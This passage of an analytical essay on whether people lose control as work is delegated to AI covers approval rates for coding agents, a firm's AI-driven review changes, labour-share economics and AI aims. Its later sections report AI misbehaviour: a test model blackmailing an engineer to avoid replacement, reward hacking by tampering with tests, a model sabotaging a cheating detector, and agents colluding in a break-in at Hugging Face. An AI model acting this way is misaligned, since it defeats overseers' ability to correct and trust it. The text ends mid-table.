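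The market forces that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on do push the other way, but mostly when a failure comes quickly and harms the firm that caused it, as when its system buys rotten timber. These forces are much weaker when the harm appears years later or falls on someone else, as with illegal logging.

### Approving without reading

Most published figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could be reading every request carefully and still approve this many, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

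Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

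These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. But users' behaviour outside the experiment suggests that many don't want to check each command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off, either entirely or for a type of command.

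Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for individual commands. They can judge a plan by whether it does what they want, which they know better than anyone, whereas approving a command is a technical question whose answer is nearly always yes. People may therefore keep directing AI systems long after they have stopped correcting individual steps.

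Anthropic's solution was to delegate the approvals as well, and in August 2026 it made an automated check the default on most of its paid plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so keeping human approval as a second check would have added very little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The users in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is reasonable evidence that handing over approvals reduces accidents. The change is also a good example of the sensible steps that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, because users who accept the new default have fewer occasions to correct the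 agent.

Experience with an AI agent seems to make people delegate more to it. Resilient Cyber, summarising an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and intervening, so this oversight depends on somebody continuing to watch.

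### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a whole company as it handed work to AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that the author asks colleagues to accept, and merging it adds them to the program. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To allow for other causes, they also made comparisons with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

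The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and its review process had changed a great deal:

| | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

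The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. By these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review. In less than a year, part of its work had moved from the approval stage to something like sampling.

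Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure would not reveal undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain. A steady rate of undone changes also gives managers a good reason to delegate more, so it provides little reassurance about control.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that firms must delegate quickly or fail. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when she started using AI, and the rest of the gain came over months of use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output at the company about 1.5 times by April 2026. The company had no limit on AI spending and many new projects, so they expected larger gains there than usual. They also measured output by the number of pull requests, not by what the changes were worth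 to customers. A competitor that had waited six months would probably have survived, but managers may not wait. He and colleagues mention that Shopify expects all its employees to use AI effectively, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

### One engineer and 64 agents

People can keep more control at the sampling stage if they have a good way to test the results. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and now belongs to Anthropic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), on the Bun website, he describes how he had agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model worked at a time, and two other copies reviewed each change. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have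 needed about a year.

The agents added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take a person about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read samples of the output and corrected the agents' instructions instead of their code. He first spent three hours with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. When agents disrupted each other's work, he had Claude forbid the commands responsible. When they removed error messages by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

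He could do this safely because Bun already had tests with more than a million individual checks. He confirmed that the tests had run and passed before he accepted the new version, and until then he could have thrown it away. So he directed the work, corrected the process behind it and could stop it, though he never read most of the code. The team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. According to Bun, Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

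Translating a program is unusually easy to supervise, because the old version defines what the new one should do. Our furniture maker has no test of whether it was right to trust a new supplier. The tests also helped Sumner because they existed before the agents started. If an AI system had written them alongside the new code, the same misunderstanding could have appeared in both.

### How far this is from most economic activity

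The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The question used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has covered any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm now counts even if it only uses a chatbot to write advertisements, so comparing the new figures with older ones would exaggerate the growth.

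Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50% to 60%. But the paper also reports that 57% of all firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

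The consultancy McKinsey asked more directly about AI agents in its survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, meaning they were extending their use beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the figures down by function, with 12% of all respondents scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey's survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, but these were not a random sample of the world's firms, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Census Bureau's.

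These figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on the share of decisions AI systems make, though none of them measures that share. If every American firm that uses AI had handed over half of its decisions, which is surely far too high, AI would make about 16% of business decisions, weighted by employment. The third premise is therefore clearly false as a description of the present.

It is harder to dismiss as a forecast. Firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, and at that pace half of them would be using AI in about four years, many of them only for advice. But a single firm can change very fast even while adoption across the economy is slow. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests attributed to AI rose from close to zero to about 90% in roughly a year. Whether the rest of the economy follows depends largely on whether other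 work becomes as easy to hand over and check as programming, where computers can test much of the result.

### The child monarch

People might formally keep the final say and still have little influence. Grace and Young compare them to a child monarch such as Henry VI, who became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. A child king has official power but finds it hard to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent. By the same reasoning, people will let AI systems make most decisions because the systems are better at it, and so will lose control of the future.

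AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (x-risk means existential risk) adds that such systems may manipulate the situation to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. It quotes Cotra's version of the comparison, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews, trial periods and references don't help the child much, because a capable fraud can do as well in all of them as an honest candidate.

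Real child kings had the advantage of growing up, and their advisers knew they would, whereas people have no reason to expect that they will catch up with AI. On the other hand, adults can read accounts, dismiss advisers and write rules for them before becoming dependent. The comparison applies even if the advisers are loyal, because a child with devoted regents still isn't governing.

Grace and Young reply that people already own software that does its job far better than they could, and it has not disempowered them. A satnav finds routes better than most drivers, but the driver still decides where to go. They also point out that companies are more competent than any individual customer, and that people protect themselves by keeping track of which companies they can trust and making them compete. People could treat AI systems the same way.

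The reply is convincing for the satnav because the driver chose the destination, will notice if she arrives somewhere else, and can use another app or a map. The purchasing manager at the advice stage is in much the same position. At the results stage, she may not learn for years how the system kept prices down. She could compare it with a rival system, but if only another AI system can judge the comparison, she is like Cotra's heir asking one stranger to vouch for another. Competition for customers also protects people only while they have money to spend. The reply therefore holds as long as people can judge the results for themselves and could manage without the system while they replace it.

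## What influence people keep when production no longer needs them

People can play rival AI providers off against each other only while they have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. The argument's fourth premise is that a group that is outthought, outnumbered and no longer needed cannot keep control. Being needed can make up for being weaker, as it did to some extent for Indians under British rule.

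### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The implicit reason is that these institutions could not function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit reason more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

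Somebody in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and because she is paid for her own work. If AI systems did the work instead, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. People may begin to lose their place in the economy before AI systems can do their jobs. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend five years learning it, and an employer has little reason to pay for her training. Employing a person also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to an AI system.

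Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, and one that relies on conscripts has a reason to give them a say. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean.

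For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on Boyd and Richerson's work on how beliefs and customs spread. Until now they have spread only through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful idea may be able to spread without healthy people to carry it. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies now take on the character easily. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Sydney did little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and it became famous because people shared the conversations.

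Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems will not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Owning everything and directing little

Human-directed spending is the share of all spending whose purpose a person chooses. Suppose an economy has 100 units of income. Wages are 60, and workers choose how to spend them. Capital income (profits, interest and rent) is 40. Owners personally choose how to spend half of it, and companies and funds decide how to use the rest. Human-directed spending is then 60 + 20 = 80 of the 100 units.

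Later, AI systems do most of the work. Wages are 10 and capital income is 90, but owners personally direct only a tenth of the capital income, because AI systems reinvest the rest more profitably than the owners could. Human-directed spending is now 10 + 9 = 19, although people still own everything. The table shows the two changes separately.

| | Wages | Capital income | Part of capital income that owners direct | Human-directed spending |
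|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | Half | 80 |
| Only wages fall | 10 | 90 | Half | 55 |
| Owners only direct less | 60 | 40 | A tenth | 64 |
| Both happen | 10 | 90 | A tenth | 19 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the loss of wages and the delegation of investment are more dangerous together. It hardly matters who manages the capital while people earn most of the income as wages, but it matters a great deal once nearly all income comes from capital.

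By this measure, an investor keeps some influence when she tells an AI system to earn the highest return it can. She has some power to direct because she chose the goal, and some power to stop because she can still sell her shares if the law protects her. But she has little power to correct, because she doesn't know how her money is being used.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people lose influence over the economy but may be richer than ever. If total income in the example grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, people's 19% is 190 units, more than twice the 80 they directed at the start. Something similar can happen in culture. Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

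In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could happen because growth doesn't create more land, and energy and raw materials may also stay scarce. If AI-run businesses and people spent the same proportion of their money on land, people's share of the land would fall from 80% to 19% no matter how much the economy grew. Films and medical advice might cost almost nothing while food and housing became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position with cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

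Relative disempowerment doesn't automatically lead to absolute disempowerment. People with 190 units to spend have lost much of their control, but nobody is treating them badly yet. For absolute disempowerment to follow, AI-run businesses would have to compete with people for the same scarce resources, outbid them, and face no law that set enough aside for human use. Extinction would require people to lose even the resources they need to survive, which Kulveit and colleagues consider plausible.

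### How a loss in one domain speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three domains can do harm as easily as it can protect. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on replacing them and persuading the public that the change is good. With weaker limits, it would replace more workers and have more to spend.

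Using a healthy institution to repair a failing one can also weaken the healthy one. In the example, people directly control 19 units and AI systems the other 81. Suppose the state takes 40 of those 81 in tax and gives them to people as a basic income. Human-directed spending recovers to 59, but about two-thirds of it now comes from the state. Because the state no longer depends on taxes from people's work, it can now mistreat them without damaging its own revenue, and it can threaten to cut their income.

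In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles similarly argues that basic income gives people money to live on but not power in a society where they have no jobs. She suggests considering whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure for the power those jobs carry, rather than for the usual reason of protecting the people who hold them.

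A few owners might also keep control while everybody else loses it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that owners and workers have always depended on each other, and that capable AI and robots would end that dependence. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution. Elites who needed neither workers nor soldiers would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. Humans would still direct the AI systems, but most people would have no more influence than if no human did. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and he sees the main conflict as between humans.

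### Horses and samurai

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, just as horses had when farmers bought tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Earlier machines had made horses more useful. Their numbers rose several-fold in the railway age, partly because horses were still needed to haul goods to and from the stations. The horse population collapsed only when engines could do that work too.

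The history of horses is a reason not to assume that a technology will keep raising demand for workers because it has done so in the past. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model with the same pattern, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

The history of horses shows that demand for a worker's labour can disappear, but it doesn't show what happens to workers who have rights. When farm horses were no longer needed, their owners stopped breeding them and sold many for slaughter. The horses had no property, no vote and no control over their own breeding. Nobody else is entitled to decide whether an unemployed person should exist, and she may have savings, a family or a pension.

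Carvalho mentions the samurai as a human case. These hereditary Japanese warriors had trained with swords all their lives, but after the change of government in 1868 they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The government introduced conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds and banned most of them from wearing swords. A large group rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. The samurai lost their centuries-old privileges within ten years of the new government's arrival. But former samurai also ran that government, and many others became officials, teachers and businessmen, because the new state still needed educated people.

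### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives largely on income from sources such as oil instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as evidence that governments become less responsive to their citizens when they depend on them less. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends, and the government can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

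The evidence for this effect is disputed. "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that predate oil wealth may survive it.

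Oil states are also a poor guide to an economy run by AI because they still need people. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's oil production and helped bring down the Shah. AI systems could replace oil workers, tax officials and soldiers, so citizens might have less influence than in any oil state. But citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have received free health care and well-paid government jobs without much political power, so a government that doesn't need its people can still treat them well for as long as it chooses to.

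Being needed is not enough to give people influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait and Qatar but have even less political influence than the citizens, and enslaved people were indispensable to the economies that exploited them. People also have to be able to withhold their work, which laws and violence can prevent. But people don't lose all influence as soon as nobody needs them. Pensioners produce little but have considerable power at elections in many countries, partly because workers expect to grow old and because people staff the courts that protect pensions. Their example therefore doesn't show that everyone could produce little at the same time and still have power.

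### What economic models predict

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for continued growth and might include science, decision-making, policing, national security, and food and energy production. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, literature, hospitality and judging court cases, doesn't need to increase for the economy to keep growing.

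AI eventually does all the bottleneck work in his model, either alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Wages do not fall to zero, because using a computer for one task means not using it for another. But they cannot rise above the cost of doing the same work with computers. If replacing a gardener takes computing power that could otherwise earn $30 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $30. Wages are higher on average than before AI could do all this work, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income approaches zero. The model implies that

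highest possible labour share = H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the computing power that exists and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work. When the two are equal, labour can receive at most half of all income. After six more doublings of computing power, the limit is about 1.5%. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI estimated for AI chips, this would take three and a half years.

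These results depend on strong assumptions. AI cannot yet do every kind of work, and energy or materials may limit the growth of computing power. The simplest version of the model also has only two inputs, labour and computing power, so it can't show whether $30 an hour would still pay for a home if AI-run businesses were bidding for the land.

Many economists would object that comparative advantage protects human workers. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he frees her to spend more time on surgery. By the same reasoning, AI systems that could do more valuable work elsewhere would leave some tasks to people. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* relates this argument to the comparison of people with ants. Even a far more capable party might gain from trading with ants, because its own time and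 resources are limited. Katja Grace has argued that the main reason humans don't trade with ants is that humans and ants can't talk to each other, a problem people would not have with AI systems.

Restrepo accepts that trade would continue, but not that people would keep the essential jobs. If people grew all the food while AI systems made everything else, more computing power would greatly increase the output of everything except food. Food would then become so expensive that using AI for farming too would be profitable. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, because a much larger trading partner can produce both goods.

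Restrepo has suggested that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough (Fortune, 2026). That could help workers' incomes, but they would still lose influence, because a strike by potters and novelists wouldn't stop the electricity supply, and the people who could once have stopped it would no longer work there.

Restrepo sorts jobs by their importance for growth, which differs from their importance for power. He lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, although a judge can stop a government from taking someone's house. If he is right, a country could reserve its courts for human judges without slowing growth much, which jesswhittles' suggestion would favour. Reserving policing and defence for people, who can refuse an order to use force, would slow growth much more.

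Carvalho doubts that people would even keep the skills that comparative advantage depends on. They might invest less in learning as AI improved, and young people would have fewer skilled adults to learn from. An AI system could then replace people without improving further, because their skills had declined.

Models that allow for new human tasks are less bleak. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the labour share falls as AI expands, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if enough appear to replace those that people lose. Nobody yet knows how strongly new tasks will offset automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends partly on two opposing changes. The set of tasks that only people can do shrinks, but AI may make people more productive at those that remain. If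 the set shrank to a tenth of its size while people's work in it became ten times as valuable, the changes could cancel out.

The disagreement is largely about whether there will always be something new for people to do. A reader who replied to jesswhittles pointed out that programming was not a human skill 500 years ago, and that nobody knew almost everyone could learn to drive until there were cars. But an AI system might learn the next new skill before people do. Earlier machines could not learn new trades, so the long record of new jobs replacing old ones is weaker evidence than it seems that people will always find new work.

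### What pay and employment show so far

If production were ceasing to need people, workers would probably receive a falling share of income, and jobs would become harder to find. In the United States the labour share, which is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay, is at its lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first reported a record low for the first quarter of 2026, and its next two quarterly releases also reported record lows:

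| Quarter of 2026 | Labour share | Change in real hourly pay over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53.7% | +0.6% |
| Second, revised | 52.8% | −0.1% |
| Third | 53.0% | +1.0% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter, compared with 52.8% in its previous release. It had revised its earlier data by then, so the two figures are not directly comparable and the labour share may not have recovered. Real pay rose over the year, but output grew faster, which is why the labour share was at a record low.

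Most of the decline in labour's share happened before AI could have caused it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the share as stable at around 60% for over a century, use a different data series. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and manufacturing moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. *Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that further automation could raise average wages while reducing labour's share, though inequality would grow because so few people own most of the capital.

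The employment figures are mixed. American employers added two million jobs in 2024 but 584,000 in 2025, and only 29,000 in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. But unemployment was only 4.2% in September. Immigration may explain part of the slowdown. One research group estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, so some employers may be hiring less because they cannot find workers, not because they no longer need them.

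Mass replacement of workers should reduce job openings and increase layoffs. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 7.5 million openings in September, slightly more than in August, and little change in layoffs, at 1.6 million. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked grew by 0.1%. One would expect this if AI were doing more of the work, but it also happens in many ordinary quarters of strong productivity growth. National totals could hide losses in particular occupations, but they do not show that the economy can do without its workers.

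A falling labour share also doesn't show how much spending people direct, because it doesn't measure whether owners still choose how their money is used. Most of the danger comes from owners no longer making that choice. In the earlier example, if wages fell from 60 units to 53 and owners still directed half of the rest, human-directed spending would fall only from 80 to 76.5. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and AI's share of output as a category separate from labour and capital.

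### Whether people would resist

Workers may resist losing their income and influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition. Jedlička objects that their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, but none that slows the process, such as layoffs that provoke a revolt.

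Jedlička's historical examples of such resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees early signs of a similar response to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He thinks the workers whom AI displaces may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals. AI would also have defenders, including employees and suppliers of AI companies whose livelihoods depend on it, so a lasting political conflict could follow.

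Jedlička expects this conflict to take different forms in different places. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while China's government can control both the technology and what people read about it. Disempowerment is therefore unlikely to be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. That is a serious problem for a country that fears invasion, but less so for one that only falls behind economically, since small and relatively poor countries have long governed themselves next to richer ones.

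His main proposal is a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people would bring about because they expect a technological singularity. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI progress becomes so rapid that it transforms society, and a social singularity could redirect or halt AI development before then. Expectations can affect events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes it to fail, so a prediction of lost control could help prevent the loss.

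*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves a real gap on resistance, but people who resist may still fail. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers suppressed the Luddites. Courts also punished the Swing rioters harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Jedlička calls the direct impact of these revolts often short-lived and warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could predict unrest and stop it before it became dangerous.

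The outcome may depend mostly on when people resist. After a 148-day strike, Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed their scripts. If AI could have written the scripts, the studios could have waited. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. By then, people might have lost the power to do damage by refusing to work, which made many earlier revolts effective. People who want to keep influence would therefore do better to demand limits while their work still matters, but that is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss, because unemployment is low and pay is rising.

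## What AI systems aim at, and who shapes it

Even if people can no longer do damage by refusing to work, they might still be safe if the AI systems that replace them do what people want. The largest difference between the two cases is that people shape what AI systems aim at, while chimpanzees did not make humans and had no say in what humans would care about. People write the text that AI systems learn from, decide what to reward in training, and discard versions they dislike.

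Alignment is a way of directing a system in advance. If the furniture maker's manager could be certain that her purchasing system would never buy illegally logged timber, she would lose little by not reading its orders. How far people can rely on alignment depends on what AI systems would aim at if left alone and how precisely training can change those aims.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

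Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 Twitter post that humans will remain the "apex species" even when AI systems are more intelligent than they are. He called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. Some people have a drive to dominate, he wrote, because humans evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, while orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, do not. He also argued that the most intelligent humans don't rule the others. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of the staff don't want the leader's job. LeCun expects people to design AI systems to be like such staff.

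He is right that being good at solving problems does not imply a wish to rank above others, but his examples are weaker. Adult male orangutans fight each other over females, so a mostly solitary life has not removed rivalry. Staff are loyal partly because of temperament, but also because they need their salaries and would have trouble finding accomplices. Some take over anyway. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, a largely administrative post, and used its control over appointments to defeat better-known rivals. He was an exception among human officials, but copies of an AI system share a temperament, so if one copy is disposed to take over, all of them may be.

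LeCun's objection refutes the claim that AI systems will dominate people simply because they are clever. It is weaker against the comparison with chimpanzees, whose numbers fell because loggers wanted timber, not because anyone wished to dominate them. AI systems could likewise displace people while pursuing other goals.

### Why different aims call for the same means

Suppose the furniture maker tells its purchasing system to cut spending on timber by 5% this year. A bigger budget would help, because the system could buy in bulk. Access to the warehouse records would help too. The system also has to stay on, because it can't meet a December target if somebody switches it off in March. It doesn't have to value money, access or survival for their own sake to have a use for them, and a system told to cure a disease or collect stamps could use all three as well.

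The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described this pattern in 2008, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. According to the Greek news site Madata, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in 2025 that intelligent AI systems will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control.

A toy calculation shows why staying switched on serves most aims an AI system could have. Suppose switching the system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any of nine others. If its aim is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is better for nine aims out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In the simplified environments they studied, most possible aims favour actions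 that keep more options open.

But developers do not pick an AI system's aims at random. They could train a system to prefer stopping when someone tells it to, and then it would not matter how many other aims were possible. The theorem also concerns systems that choose the best possible action over a long period. A system that aims only to finish today's order has little use for a bigger budget next year, and asking for one may delay the order.

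Ngo's argument in *AGI safety from first principles* holds only if AI systems both plan far ahead and do not want to do what people tell them. A far-sighted system that wanted to obey might gather resources, but it would hand them back on request. Ngo also defends thinking about AI motives in partly human terms, because it is unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

There is some evidence that AI systems will act to preserve themselves. Madata mentions a model that learned of an engineer's affair from an email and tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. This happened in a 2025 test by Anthropic, which had invented the engineer, the engineer's company and the affair, and had left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. The test shows that such behaviour is possible but does not establish that it is common.

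### How training shapes what a system does

Developers shape a modern AI system's aims indirectly, by choosing a way to score its behaviour and training it until it scores well. At first the system only learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct token more likely. After this stage, the system can continue harmful and benign text equally well. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, which makes it act like a helpful assistant.

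In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the system attempts a task many times and a scorer marks each attempt. Training then makes whatever the system did in the high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not the developers had it in mind. Suppose a system is learning to repair programs. It can fix the fault, which earns the reward 40% of the time, or tamper with the test that checks the repair, which earns it 90% of the time. In a simple model, each round of training changes the odds as follows:

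new odds of tampering = old odds × (success rate of tampering ÷ success rate of honest work)

The odds of tampering grow 2.25 times each round, so a system that starts by tampering in 1% of attempts will tamper in more than half of them after six rounds. If the developers catch half of the tampering and give it no reward, tampering succeeds 45% of the time and still makes up more than half of attempts after about 40 rounds. If they catch 60% of it, it succeeds 36% of the time and dies out. The developers' checks can miss some tampering, but they must make it earn reward less often than honest work does. This is hardest when a task is so difficult that honest work rarely succeeds.

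A perfect score in training may not show what an AI system is aiming at, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to move right, which had worked as well in training as looking for the coin.

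Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts.

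People shape what AI systems aim at, though much of the time they don't mean to. They do it by writing the training text, rating answers, programming the scorers, and complaining as customers when an assistant gives up too early.

### What agents wanted from Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually good evidence about aims, because investigators could read what the agents wrote as they reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts examined during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises and told them to solve each one through a particular weakness. The exercises' designers estimated that 30% to 40% could not be solved that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately got in touch with each other, and about 700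 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
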